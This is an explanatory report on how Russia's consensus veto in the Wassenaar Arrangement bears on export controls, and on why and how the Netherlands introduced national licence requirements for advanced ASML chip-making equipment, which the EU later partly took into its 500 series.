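# Russia's veto in the Wassenaar Arrangement and the Dutch national export controls on ASML tools

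## How the Wassenaar Arrangement decides, and what Russia has blocked since 2022

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a voluntary forum of 42 states that agree on which weapons, and which civilian goods with military uses, should require a government export licence. It decides by consensus, so every member, including Russia, has a veto. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Western officials have accused it of using that veto to keep new technologies off the forum's control lists. Several governments have since written their own rules, including the Netherlands, which in 2023 introduced a national licence requirement for exporting chip-making machines from the Dutch company ASML.

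### Licences, lists and lithography

Dual-use items are goods, software or technology with both civilian and military uses. Car plants, shipyards and armed forces all use lasers, for example. Governments put the items that worry them on a control list, which describes each one by technical parameters, such as wavelength, power or precision, and not by maker or model. An exporter whose product falls within the parameters must apply for a licence, and officials then look at the buyer, the destination and the likely use. Listing an item is therefore neither a ban nor a sanction. Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta of SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, explained in June 2026 that export controls traditionally apply to all recipients, while trade sanctions single out a state or a buyer in order to change its behaviour.

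ASML makes lithography machines, which use light to print the pattern of a chip onto a silicon wafer. The finest detail such a machine can print is roughly k × λ / NA, where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (the numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the optics can handle, and k depends on the printing process. An immersion DUV tool uses deep ultraviolet light of 193 nm and keeps a layer of water between lens and wafer, which raises NA to about 1.35, above the limit of 1 in air. An EUV tool uses extreme ultraviolet light of about 13.5 nm, with an NA of 0.33 in the standard models. For the same k, the EUV tool prints detail about three and a half times finer than the immersion tool.

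A chipmaker can narrow that gap with an immersion DUV tool by printing a single layer in several passes. This takes longer and spoils more chips, and it works only if the machine aligns each pass very precisely with the one before. ASML is the only commercial maker of EUV tools, but Nikon of Japan is an established competitor in immersion DUV tools.

### From COCOM to Wassenaar

During the Cold War, Western states coordinated their export controls through COCOM, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. It had 17 members, lasted from 1950 to March 1994, and aimed to keep sensitive goods from communist states. Most of its work was hidden from the public. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, was agreed in December 1995. *Export Controls—International Coordination* (Casey, 2023), a report for the US Congress, describes a forum that published its lists, named no adversary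 and was open to almost any state that met its criteria. Russia and other former Soviet states helped found it. Some members of Congress doubted early on that such a mixed group could coordinate controls against particular countries.

Russia's inclusion was in line with an agreement the US and Russian presidents had made at a summit in Vancouver in April 1993 to remove obstacles to Russia's access to the world high-technology market, according to *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a profile by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation. India was the last state to join, in 2017. China applied in the 2000s, but its application stalled because members were concerned about its proliferation record.

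### From a proposal to a law

A new entry starts as a proposal from one member. The 2022 review had 105 national proposals, according to Brockmann's *The multilateral export control regimes*, SIPRI's yearbook chapter on that year. An Experts Group, which the Netherlands has chaired since January 2025, then negotiates the text. Much of the difficulty is in setting thresholds low enough to catch the goods that matter but high enough to exclude ordinary commercial goods. Agreed texts go to the plenary, a meeting of all members normally held in Vienna each December. If no state objects, the entry is added to the list.

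Under the Initial Elements of July 1996, the Arrangement's founding document, the admission of new members "will be based on consensus", in a passage Casey quotes. In practice, Brockmann notes, members make all their decisions by consensus, from list entries to guidelines.

A government can veto changes to the control lists, but not individual sales. If one government refuses to license an export, another may approve the same sale, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2023). NTI's profile states that Wassenaar, unlike COCOM, has no veto over list revisions, which is hard to reconcile with decision by consensus. NTI's reason is that each government can decide whether to follow an agreed restriction, but this doesn't determine whether a government can block a revision.

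Plenary decisions bind members politically, not legally, so each state still has to change its own law, which takes time. The United States put some of the December 2021 decisions into force in August 2022 and others only in February 2023, according to *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. The list that Wassenaar published on 5 December 2024 became part of EU law in November 2025, according to the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025).

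Annex I is the common EU control list, attached to the Dual-Use Regulation of 2021 and binding in every member state. The EU built it from the lists of Wassenaar and three similar groups, which deal with nuclear goods, missiles, and chemical and biological weapons. This was partly practical, because goods move freely inside the single market, which makes a control only as effective as the weakest national list, and most EU governments had already accepted the groups' texts. It was also political. When the EU revised its rules in 2021, it generally avoided authorising EU-wide controls on security grounds for items outside those groups' lists, as Martin Chorzempa and Laura von Daniels explained in a 2023 paper for the German research institute SWP. An objection in Wassenaar could therefore also keep an item out of Annex I.

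### What passed and what did not, 2022–2025

Chorzempa and von Daniels called the arrangement "frozen". SIPRI's researchers review it every year and have consistently found that members were still making incremental updates. The yearly record supports SIPRI's general finding, but it also shows where the problems are.

Most of that record comes from a statement that the plenary's chair publishes each December. The statement is the chair's own, so it does not need the agreement of all members. Brockmann credits this for the statement still being published in 2022, when the missile and nuclear groups failed to agree on public statements. It lists successes and gives no information about proposals that failed.

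Nine months into the war, the Wassenaar Arrangement's plenary chair, Eoin O'Leary of Ireland, reported new controls on supersonic flight technology and a type of submarine motor, plus updated entries for high-performance computers and certain lasers (*Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes*, 2022). Members were still discussing proposals on quantum technology, additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing), the interception of communications and the jamming of drones. Brockmann, citing an October 2022 presentation by the Wassenaar secretariat, thought these proposals would probably need more time "irrespective of the geopolitical situation".

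The next plenary again produced new entries. In the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2023 Outcomes* (2023), Jaideep Mazumdar of India listed controls on equipment for making certain electronic components and updates for high-performance electronics. But members did not agree on the key emerging technologies, and this time there was a specific allegation against Russia. Brockmann and Héau wrote in *The multilateral export control regimes*, the SIPRI chapter on 2023, that Russia "reportedly" blocked US proposals on certain quantum technologies. They also wrote that the Netherlands intended to propose controls on advanced chip-making equipment, and that the Dutch trade minister expected Russia might block those too.

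For 2024 Debora Lepre of Italy reported, in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024), new controls on sub-orbital spacecraft and on technology for producing the metal powders that high-performance 3D printers use. The powders are worth noticing, since additive manufacturing was among the subjects still open two years earlier. At least one piece of that file got through with Russia in the room. Members also clarified an entry on substrates for semiconductor manufacturing. (NTI's summary of the same meeting has it adopting controls on intrusion software and network surveillance, neither of which appears among the results Lepre listed.)

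The 2025 results look more limited. In the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025), Kaifu Atsushi of Japan described updated entries for lasers, imaging sensors, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites, and the removal of some temperature sensors and underwater lights that no longer had military significance. Unlike the three earlier chairs, Kaifu announced no "new" controls, although the list of examples was not exhaustive. *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, in SIPRI's yearbook for 2026, attributes the failure of several proposed additions to a Russian veto, and reports that a growing number of states, and the EU, went on to adopt controls on items that members had discussed at Wassenaar.

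The December 2026 plenary, chaired by South Korea, was due to mark the arrangement's thirtieth anniversary. No result was public as of 5 December.

### How strong the evidence of a Russian veto is

The entries that Wassenaar members adopt are public, but their objections are confidential, so the evidence against Russia comes largely from what officials of other governments have chosen to disclose. The claim about quantum technology that Brockmann and Héau qualify with "reportedly" comes from a public talk by Alan Estevez, then the US under secretary of commerce in charge of export controls. The Dutch minister's remark was a prediction. In a January 2024 factsheet, the European Commission (2024) blamed "certain members" without naming any. By May, EU trade commissioner Valdis Dombrovskis was speaking openly of controls whose formal adoption "is blocked by Russia", but his remarks as quoted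 in Export Compliance Daily's *EU Pursuing New Law to Adopt Wassenaar Controls Vetoed by Russia* (2024) did not identify the controls.

All of these officials come from governments opposed to Russia over Ukraine, so they have a reason to want it to take the blame. Still, indirect evidence supports their account. In its 2024 conclusions on export controls, the Council of the European Union, where national ministers meet, referred to "commitments accepted by the Member States" within the control groups. Ministers would hardly describe a half-finished draft that way, so EU governments had evidently accepted some texts. This fits obstruction by one state or a few better than it fits a general technical disagreement. Nobody outside the negotiations can check whether Russia was always alone, because once one member has announced that it will object, any other member with doubts can keep quiet.

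Another possible explanation is that the Arrangement works slowly. Adding a technology to the list can take up to three years, according to Altynay Junusova and William Alan Reinsch in *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, a late 2024 paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. They blame such delays on the need for unanimity among 42 members, the single plenary a year, and the difficulty of removing Russia. Brockmann identifies a cause unrelated to Russia: technical limits for a young technology are hard to write and quickly become outdated. A slow process could explain much of the delay in 2022 and 2023. It is a much less convincing explanation by the end of 2025, when the quantum proposals had been under discussion for more than three years and several governments had written controls on quantum computers into national law.

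Reduced American effort may also have contributed to the weak results in 2025. In March 2025, according to Bromley and Maletta, the US Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings. The United States had until recently been a leading member, so less effort on its part would probably mean fewer finished proposals, whatever Russia did.

Members kept amending the lists every year, and they agreed on Italy, Japan and South Korea as successive chairs, even though all three had joined the sanctions on Russia. The arrangement as a whole was therefore not gridlocked, but it was close to gridlock on new entries for quantum computers and advanced chip-making, where the strategic stakes are highest.

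Russia's own reasons are harder to document. Junusova and Reinsch report, at second hand, that Russia sees membership as a sign of international status and a way to "ensure that the WA is not directed against it", and that it will veto proposals that could harm its economic or security interests. On that account, it is rational for Russia to let an entry on parachutes pass and block one on quantum computers. Russia has been under Western technology sanctions since 2022 and has little to gain from helping other countries restrict the supply further.

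### "Wassenaar minus one"

American and European officials began seriously discussing ways around the veto in January 2024, at a meeting of the EU–US Trade and Technology Council. The debate became known as "Wassenaar minus one", a label that covers quite different proposals.

The most direct option is to expel Russia, whose 2022 invasion of Ukraine most members regard as a breach of Wassenaar's principles, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Multilateral export controls*. But the arrangement has no expulsion procedure, and creating or using one would need consensus, which means Russia's consent. Junusova and Reinsch add that an attempt could alienate other members and leave the arrangement "minus several" of them.

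Another proposal is to leave the forum to Russia and found a new one among like-minded states. Researchers and former officials, mostly American, have argued for this since 2022. A smaller group could decide faster, and it could openly target particular countries, as COCOM did. Many Europeans worry about such targeting because they expect China to treat any such club as a provocation. A new group would also cover fewer countries. India and Turkey are Wassenaar members, and non-members such as Taiwan, Singapore and Israel maintain similar lists. Chorzempa and von Daniels warn that the club's controls offer only an illusion of security if a country outside it can supply the same goods. Many states have also tied their domestic law to the Wassenaar lists and would need a replacement. These proposals have not gained much support, which Bromley and Maletta take as a sign that the existing groups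 do something no substitute yet does.

The remaining option is matching national controls, where each government enacts at home the text that failed in Vienna. This requires no treaty or vote, and Russia has no say. Governments put this into practice during 2024. The table lists the measures that CSIS recorded outside the Netherlands.

| Date in 2024 | State | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February | France | National controls on quantum computing and advanced semiconductors |
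| 11 March | United Kingdom | Controls on quantum computing, semiconductors and additive manufacturing |
| 19 June | Canada | Quantum computing and advanced semiconductors added to its list |
| 1 July | Italy | National list with stricter controls on semiconductors and quantum technologies |
| 1 August | Spain | Stricter rules on dual-use technologies |
| 14 August | Australia | Updated Defence and Strategic Goods List |
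| 6 September | United States | Controls on quantum computing, chip-making equipment, advanced transistor technology and additive manufacturing |
| 8 September | Japan | Wider controls on semiconductors, quantum computing and scanning electron microscopes |
| 15 September | Finland | New act on exports of dual-use items |
| 3 October | Norway | Controls on "critical goods and technologies" |

The measures vary in kind, from a new export law in Finland to a French list of quantum parts, but they repeatedly cover quantum computing, semiconductors and 3D printing, all of which had been discussed at Wassenaar. Some governments openly acknowledged the connection. Japan wanted to "supplement the Wassenaar Arrangement", and Norway argued that controls work only if as many countries as possible introduce the same ones.

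The US export controls of 6 September 2024 gave other states a reason to adopt matching ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security introduced them together with a licence exception for countries that had equivalent controls. US companies could ship listed items to those countries without the licence required for other destinations. The exception covered 24 technologies. At the time of Junusova and Reinsch's analysis, eleven countries qualified, nine in Europe plus Japan and Australia, though not every country qualified for every technology. A government that wanted easier trade with the United States could get it by copying the relevant entry into its own control list, which no other state could block.

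Some of the experts whose views Junusova and Reinsch collected see this licensing system as the future of export controls, and as already a multilateral regime in effect. Unlike under the old procedure, the United States decides whose controls count as equivalent, and if partners fail to follow, it may go back to acting alone and claiming authority over exports from their territory. Bromley and Maletta object that controls adopted outside the established groups disrupt the joint technology assessments and information exchange needed to write good control list entries. The American Chamber of Commerce to the EU said smaller firms were struggling with conflicting national rules, and VDMA, the German engineering association, wanted all Wassenaar members to enact the discussed proposals whether or not Russia vetoed them.

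Because national controls differ within the EU, a company can freely move a machine that needs an export licence in one member state to another that has no such rule, and export it from there. Dombrovskis cited this loophole in 2024 when he argued for a single EU list. The Council asked the Commission to examine whether Article 17 of the Dual-Use Regulation, which lets the Commission amend Annex I, could be used to add the items that member states had accepted but Wassenaar had not adopted. Such items entered Annex I in November 2025 as the 500 series.

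## Why the Netherlands acted nationally in 2023

On 8 March 2023, more than two years before the 500 series existed, the Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, told parliament by letter that the Netherlands would draw up its own control list for advanced chip-making equipment. The letter, published by the Tweede Kamer (the lower house) as *Brief van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking* (2023), named the most advanced immersion DUV lithography and deposition, which lays thin films of material on a wafer. The same day, ASML told investors in its *Statement regarding additional export controls* (2023) that it would need licences to ship its most advanced immersion DUV systems.

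The case for a national measure has four premises:

1. The most advanced immersion DUV tools were not on the common EU list, Annex I.
2. Adding them through Wassenaar needed Russia's consent.
3. The EU amended Annex I only to follow what Wassenaar and similar groups had agreed.
4. EU law lets a member state control unlisted items itself, for reasons of public security or human rights.

The first premise is easy to confirm, but the others need more qualification. During the Tweede Kamer's question time (*Vragenuur*) in November 2022, Schreinemacher said that EUV technology was already on the Wassenaar list, while DUV was a matter of national competence. The rule that followed, *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), published in the Dutch government gazette, the Staatscourant, covers only equipment that the corresponding Annex I entries do not control.

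### The power in Article 9

Article 9 of the Dual-Use Regulation (Official Journal of the European Union, 2021) lets a member state ban the export of dual-use goods that Annex I leaves out, or require a licence for it, on two grounds: human rights and public security, which includes preventing terrorism. It does not allow this for economic reasons. A state does not have to try Wassenaar first or show that a proposal failed there. Russia's veto is therefore relevant to whether the Netherlands had a better option, but not to whether the Dutch measure was lawful.

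A state using Article 9 needs no approval, but it must notify the Commission and the other member states without delay and give its precise reasons. If it has drawn up a national list, it must also describe the items, and it must report any later amendment. The Commission publishes these measures and a compilation of all national lists in every official EU language.

Under Article 10, other member states can require a licence for an item on a published national list by informing the exporter that the item may be intended for uses that threaten public security or human rights. Schreinemacher hoped other governments would do this but doubted that many would, since few countries had such equipment and no state had yet used the provision. The provision was no help at first because the Commission published its first compilation of national lists on 20 October 2023 (University of Liège, 2023),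 seven weeks after the Dutch rule took effect.

The matching power in Dutch law is Article 4 of the Besluit strategische goederen, the Strategic Goods Decree. It allows the minister to ban exports of unlisted dual-use goods, or require a licence for them, by ministerial order on the same two grounds. The version published in the official bulletin of Dutch laws (Staatsblad, 2008) already included this power, and the wording in the Dutch government's *Strategic Goods Decree* (2024) differs mainly in the EU regulation it cites. A ministerial order needs no vote in parliament, so Schreinemacher could act quickly and alone.

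Article 11 of the Regulation partly closes the loophole of exporting through another member state. A government may require a licence for a transfer within the EU if it or the company knows that the item's final destination is outside the EU, and if nobody will process the item on the way. Schreinemacher, the trade minister, was not very worried about diversion. In April 2023, Eppink asked her whether machines could reach China through middlemen (Eppink and Schreinemacher, 2023, *Vragen van het lid Eppink (JA21) aan de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel*). She answered that buyers cannot simply reinstall such large and complex systems elsewhere, and that staff from the Netherlands always have to set them up, which itself requires export licences.

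### A veto expected, not recorded

Schreinemacher told the Tweede Kamer that the Netherlands would submit proposals to Wassenaar, because controls work best when many countries share them. But she thought consensus was unlikely, since Russia was a member and could block the proposals. She did not claim that Russia had already blocked a Dutch proposal. In the same letter she announced the national list, which would run "parallel and complementary" to the Wassenaar route. The list took effect on 1 September 2023, three months before that year's plenary, so the Netherlands acted before it knew whether Russia would block its proposals.

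The forecast of a Russian veto was reasonable a year into the war, but not certain, since Russia had let several new entries through at the December 2022 plenary. There appears to be no public record that anyone proposed DUV controls in Vienna or that Russia vetoed them. But proposals and discussions are confidential, as Schreinemacher pointed out, so it is unclear whether the forecast came true.

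It is just as unclear whether the other 41 members would have agreed without Russia. Russia is the only possible obstacle Schreinemacher named. The United States wanted such controls, and Japan was apparently willing to introduce its own. The law firm Mayer Brown (2023) cited a late-January *Wall Street Journal* report that Japan and the Netherlands had agreed to limit exports of chip-making equipment to China. Schreinemacher told the Tweede Kamer that EU governments broadly shared Dutch concerns about China, though some dealt with them differently and Germany's chancellor perhaps had a slightly different approach.

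Later evidence suggests agreement was possible, at least in Europe. In October 2024 the Netherlands issued a second national list covering semiconductor, quantum and 3D-printing technology, published in the Staatscourant as *Regeling aanvullende controlemaatregelen op de Verordening producten voor tweeërlei gebruik* (2024). The ministry noted that other EU countries had already taken similar measures. This is weak evidence about members such as India or Turkey, and it doesn't settle whether negotiators could have agreed on exact thresholds for lithography.

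The premise about Annex I is more accurate about EU practice in 2023 than about EU law. In a 2021 text published on the website of the Council of the European Union, the Commission said it was updating Annex I because the control groups had adopted list changes, and Schreinemacher described the step from a Wassenaar decision to Annex I as automatic. But recital 23 of *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021) requires only that updates be "in conformity with" commitments that member states have accepted as members of those groups, and a government can accept a text that the whole group never adopts. The EU later relied on that difference to move part of the Dutch list into Annex I, but in early 2023 the idea was untested and would hardly have suited a minister who wanted controls within months.

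### Why the catch-all was not enough

The Netherlands could already stop individual shipments of unlisted goods. Article 4 of the Regulation, the "catch-all" control, requires a licence for an unlisted dual-use item if the authorities inform the exporter that it is or may be intended for one of three purposes:

- chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or missiles that can deliver them;
- a military end-use in a country under an arms embargo;
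- parts for military goods that have left a member state illegally.

An exporter who knows of such a purpose must report it. Member states may also require a licence as soon as the exporter has grounds for suspicion. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Information Note* (2022) lists the Netherlands as one of seven that had done so in full.

Neither Schreinemacher, in her March letter, nor the ministry, in the note attached to the rule, explained why this was insufficient. The wording of Article 4 suggests a reason. Production equipment counts as having a military end-use only if it serves to develop, produce or maintain goods on a member state's military list. Equipment for a commercial factory making phone and server processors would normally fall outside that definition, even if some of the chips later ended up in weapons.

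China poses a further problem because it is doubtful whether the EU's embargo on it counts as an arms embargo under the Official Journal of the European Union text. That text defines an arms embargo as one imposed by a decision or common position of the Council, a decision of the Organisation for Security and Co-operation in Europe, or a binding UN Security Council resolution. The EU's embargo on China goes back to a political declaration by heads of government in June 1989.

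The catch-all also works only when someone has information about a particular buyer. With a listed item, the exporter must apply for a licence every time and name the recipient and end user before anything leaves the country. The ministry argued in the explanatory note that it had to be able to check the end user and end use beforehand. The authorities may keep a catch-all decision confidential, whereas a public list shows companies in advance which products need a licence, which Schreinemacher had said was important to them. Other member states can also copy a public list under Article 10.

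Dutch officials lacked a legal ground for stopping a sale to an ordinary commercial chipmaker. The number of cases was probably not the obstacle, since the ministry expected 24 licence applications at the start and about 20 a year afterwards for all the listed equipment. Very few Dutch companies made any of it, so officials could have written to them about each sale.

### American pressure, urgency and Dutch control

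Russia's seat in Wassenaar helps explain why the Netherlands chose a national list, but not why it wanted to control immersion DUV tools in early 2023. The government's explanation was that the technology had advanced and its military significance had grown with it. In the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking* (2022), dated 1 December, Schreinemacher set out a framework for judging exports of chip technology, with three goals: to keep Dutch goods out of unwanted uses such as weapons, to avoid strategic dependencies, and to preserve Dutch technological leadership and Western standards.

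The cabinet had adopted this framework on 18 December 2020, before the invasion of Ukraine and the US chip rules of 7 October 2022. That shows the government did not invent its concern to please the United States. But the framework set criteria for assessing licences and did not add any machine to a control list. The government applied it for more than two years without announcing a control on DUV tools.

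The American explanation fits the timing better. The October 2022 rules barred US companies, in principle, from exporting very advanced chips and chip technology to China, and barred US citizens and residents from working on advanced chip production there. Schreinemacher told parliament that the rules affected Dutch companies indirectly, through American subsidiaries and staff. The US government then spent months trying to persuade the Netherlands and Japan to adopt similar restrictions, according to the National Law Review. The Dutch announcement came in March, and WorldECR's *Dutch confirm additional semiconductor export controls* (2023) described it as long anticipated that the two countries would mirror the US curbs.

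Dutch ministers would not discuss what the Americans had asked for. They came closest in *Vragen van het lid Dassen (Volt) aan de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (Dassen and Schreinemacher, 2022). Dassen, a member of parliament, asked whether the US deputy commerce secretary, Don Graves, had requested on 1 June 2022, four months before the US rules, a ban on DUV exports. Schreinemacher declined to answer because the conversation was confidential, but she accepted that economic motives might lie behind the proposed ban.

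In December 2022, Hammelburg, Sjoerdsma and colleagues asked in *Vragen van de leden Hammelburg en Sjoerdsma (beiden D66)* about a newspaper report that the cabinet had already agreed to restrict chip technology exports to China. The ministers replied on 20 December that no policy change was under way. Eleven weeks later Schreinemacher announced one, and wrote that talks with international partners had also shown the need for additional national controls. This was the closest she came to acknowledging outside influence. The sequence makes it hard to believe that the Dutch would have acted when they did without the American campaign, though her statement doesn't prove that they gave in to pressure, since an ally's argument can also persuade a government.

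Schreinemacher rejected that reading. When Koekkoek, another member of parliament, asked whether it was wise to take a first step towards the United States, she replied that she saw any restriction as a Dutch decision about Dutch national security. She also explained that she did not want to leave the negotiations to Europe because, if EU countries put their interests "in a basket" and bargained with Washington together, they might end up giving DUV technology away, and the Netherlands would be worse off.

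The Dutch government evidently did want to keep decisions in Dutch hands, and this continued after Schreinemacher left office. In a later answer to the Tweede Kamer, the cabinet opposed the extraterritorial effect of the MATCH Act, a US bill affecting the semiconductor industry. But this wish does not explain why the Netherlands preferred a national list to a Wassenaar one. Wassenaar members decide on their own licences, so Dutch officials would have stayed in charge under a Wassenaar listing as well. A national list did, however, avoid a joint EU negotiation with Washington.

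Urgency explains the choice better than Russia's veto does. Even with Russia's consent, Wassenaar could not have added the tools before its plenary in December 2023, and the EU usually needs most of another year to update Annex I. The national rule took less than six months from announcement to entry into force. The Netherlands would probably have started with a national list even if Russia had never joined Wassenaar. Schreinemacher set no end date for the list, and Russia's membership made it likely that the list would have to last, because an international entry might never replace it.

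Despite the urgency, companies could still export the tools without a Dutch licence between March and September. Schreinemacher justified the delay by saying that companies needed time to adapt.

### What the explanatory note leaves out

Schreinemacher announced the rule on 30 June in the Dutch government's *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023), saying, "We've taken this step on national security grounds." The ministry explained in the Staatscourant's explanatory note that the listed equipment is used to make chips with an advanced architecture. These chips can be crucial to some advanced military applications, and states can use them to develop high-grade weapon systems and weapons of mass destruction. Uncontrolled exports therefore endanger public security, including international peace and stability, and could harm the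 long-term security of the Netherlands and its allies. The ministry considered a licence requirement proportionate given these risks and the exceptional Dutch position in the semiconductor supply chain.

The words Wassenaar, Russia, China and United States do not appear in the note, although Schreinemacher had named Russia and Wassenaar in her letter less than four months earlier. The note only had to justify the measure under Article 9, and neither an expected veto nor an ally's request is a valid ground under that article. The omissions therefore do not show that none of the four mattered, and the omission of the United States is not evidence of a cover-up.

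China's absence partly reflects Dutch export policy, which Schreinemacher described to Eppink as "country-neutral". She said the licence requirement applies to every destination outside the EU, and officials consider the country when they assess an application. The government also had a diplomatic reason for restraint. In April, Schreinemacher (2023) reported in *Brief van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking* that the government was discussing the measures with China, and put trade between the two countries at €73 billion in 2021.

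The note shows that the government's legal case did not depend on Russia, because every reason it gives would still have applied if Russia had left Wassenaar. The note to the second Dutch list, in October 2024, also does not mention Wassenaar or Russia. It does refer to other EU countries, but only to explain the rule's start date. The ministry cited those countries' existing controls and the need for a level playing field as reasons to bring the rule into force quickly, outside the fixed dates for new Dutch regulations.

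## What the Dutch rule covers, and how part of it became EU law

Since 1 September 2023, exporting the listed chip-making equipment from the Netherlands has required a licence from the trade minister. "Export" means taking goods out of the EU's customs territory, so ASML can deliver a machine to a chip plant in Ireland without a licence but needs one for Taiwan, South Korea or China.

Exporters apply to Dutch customs, which can ask for the sales contract, technical specifications and a statement about the end use. The minister can attach conditions to the licence, mainly to ensure that the machine reaches the stated destination and is used only as stated. According to the Staatscourant, the minister can revoke a licence if the application contained wrong or incomplete information, if the exporter broke the conditions, or if national foreign and security policy calls for it. Because the minister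 can revoke a licence on policy grounds even when the exporter is not at fault, the licence gives limited certainty until the machine has shipped.

The ministry expected 24 applications at the start and about 20 in each later year. It estimated that the first 24 would cost companies €188,000 to €334,000 in total, and that later applications would cost them €20,000 to €54,000 a year. Both amounts are small compared with the price of a single lithography machine.

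The original list covered lithography tools, three kinds of equipment for depositing or growing thin layers, EUV pellicles (membranes that keep dust off the mask carrying the chip pattern) and the machines that make those pellicles. It also covered related software and technology, and specially designed parts and accessories, so a spare part designed for a listed machine needs a licence too.

### The lithography test

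A machine that prints with light of 193 nm or longer needs a licence if it meets both of these conditions:

- its smallest printable feature is 45 nm or less;
- its overlay is 1.50 nm or less, measured between a new pattern and one that the same machine printed earlier.

The Dutch rule calculates the feature size with the resolution formula, K × λ / NA, and fixes K at 0.25. For an immersion DUV tool with a wavelength of 193 nm and a numerical aperture of 1.35, the result is 0.25 × 193 / 1.35, or about 35.7 nm, which is well under the limit.

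The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) shows that Annex I already had an entry with the same 45 nm limit, 3B001.f.1.b, but with K set at 0.35. With that value, the formula gives about 50 nm for the same machine, so it needs no licence.

| Tool | Wavelength | Aperture | Feature size at K = 0.35 (older EU entry) | Feature size at K = 0.25 (Dutch rule) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
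| Immersion DUV | 193 nm | 1.35 | 50.0 nm | 35.7 nm |
| Dry DUV | 193 nm | 0.93 | 72.6 nm | 51.9 nm |

The Dutch K value of 0.25 clearly separates dry machines from immersion machines. At that value, a 193 nm machine reaches 45 nm only with an aperture of at least 1.07, which a dry machine cannot achieve because its aperture cannot exceed 1. At the older entry's K value of 0.35, the machine would need an aperture of about 1.50, more than a layer of water allows, so in practice that entry covered no 193 nm machines.

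Both values are valid. In optics, 0.25 is the theoretical minimum for a single exposure, while 0.35 describes a less demanding process. But the choice between them determines whether a family of machines needs a licence, and a reader who compared only the 45 nm limits would miss this difference.

An immersion tool with an aperture of 1.35 always passes the feature-size test, so only overlay separates the newest models from the older ones. Overlay is also the property that multi-pass printing depends on.

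The 2023 rule also listed machines that use wavelengths below 193 nm, which include EUV tools. This had no effect, because Annex I already controlled those machines and the Dutch list excluded anything controlled under Annex I. The ministry removed the entry a year later.

### Wider controls in 2024 and 2025

Reinette Klever, a later trade minister, extended the lithography control to machines with an overlay above 1.50 nm and up to 2.40 nm. Her order, *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024), appeared in the Staatscourant on 6 September 2024 and took effect the next day. It does not list specific machines, but the new range covers ASML's NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, two older immersion tools over which the United States had already claimed licensing authority.

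The ministry expected nine applications at first and five a year after that. It gave a more cautious justification than in 2023, saying that these machines "can also" be relevant to making advanced chips with military uses. Klever also lowered a temperature threshold for one type of deposition equipment from 45 °C to 30 °C, so that entry covered more equipment.

The same order gave the Dutch entries new codes. In a code such as 3B001, the 3 stands for electronics and the B for test, inspection and production equipment. The Netherlands had used codes from that series for its own list, but the EU's 2023 update of Annex I assigned some of them to different products. Klever then moved the Dutch entries to an 800 series, where the original lithography entry became 3B801.f.5 and the new one 3B801.f.6.

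A broader extension took effect on 1 April 2025, under the Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025). It added:

- inspection systems that find defects of 21 nm or smaller on patterned 300 mm wafers, if they use one of several listed light or electron-beam technologies;
- certain systems that measure overlay or focus on production wafers, with an overlay accuracy of 0.5 nm or better;
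- equipment that raises the hourly output of a listed immersion tool by at least 1%;
- more deposition tools, and equipment for cleaning wafers or removing residues;
- software that optimises the patterns on masks for DUV lithography.

Several of these additions bear directly on multi-pass printing. Chipmakers have to measure alignment errors to correct them, and extra passes take time, some of which faster machines can recover. The ministry gave different reasons for the additions. It said that it was updating the list in line with the latest technological insights, and that uncontrolled exports of the added items could endanger public security because the chips they help make can be used in advanced military applications.

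The Dutch list still does not cover immersion tools with an overlay above 2.40 nm. To control those, officials have to rely on the catch-all control in Article 4 of the Dual-Use Regulation, which appears to have become narrower in the Netherlands. The EU's 2022 notice listed the Netherlands among the countries where an exporter who only suspects a forbidden use must apply for a licence. In the European Commission's *Information on measures adopted by Member States* (2026), the Dutch entry for this requirement is "no".

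### The gaps between national lists

The Dutch rule applies only to exports from the Netherlands. ASML builds its machines there, so the rule covers nearly all new ones. Under the general notes to Annex I, which have applied to the Dutch list since September 2024, controls cover used goods as well as new ones. But if a chip plant in another member state sells an old NXT:1980i to a buyer outside the EU, the Dutch requirement does not apply. The seller then needs a licence only if that state has its own control or uses Article 10 to apply the Dutch one.

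VATupdate's *Trade controls the European Commission publishes a summary of national control lists* (2023) reported that the first compilation of national lists, in 2023, contained only Dutch and Spanish entries. Each government still has to decide whether to use Article 10. According to the European Commission, Bulgarian law has provided for licences under Article 10 since May 2024, but this does not show that anyone has used the provision.

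The Commission's White Paper on Export Controls of 24 January 2024 warned of a "patchwork" of controls inside the single market. *EU Export Controls regulatory updates*, a slide deck on EU policy, summarises the White Paper's proposals: add items to the EU list where the international groups were delayed or blocked, create a forum for political coordination, coordinate national lists better, and bring forward an evaluation of the Dual-Use Regulation. Coordination came first, in a non-binding recommendation of 8 April 2025. Six weeks later, the governments took the step that made an EU listing possible.

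### The 500 series

On 23 May 2025 the member states told the Commission that they had all committed to controlling additional items. The Commission adopted Delegated Regulation 2025/2003 on 8 September. The European Parliament and the Council had two months to object, and the new Annex I took effect on 15 November. *EU updates dual-use control list*, a note by the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes this as the first update to include items that the international groups had not agreed on. Those items have codes in a 500 series and include quantum computers, cryogenic cooling systems, advanced computing chips and chip-making equipment.

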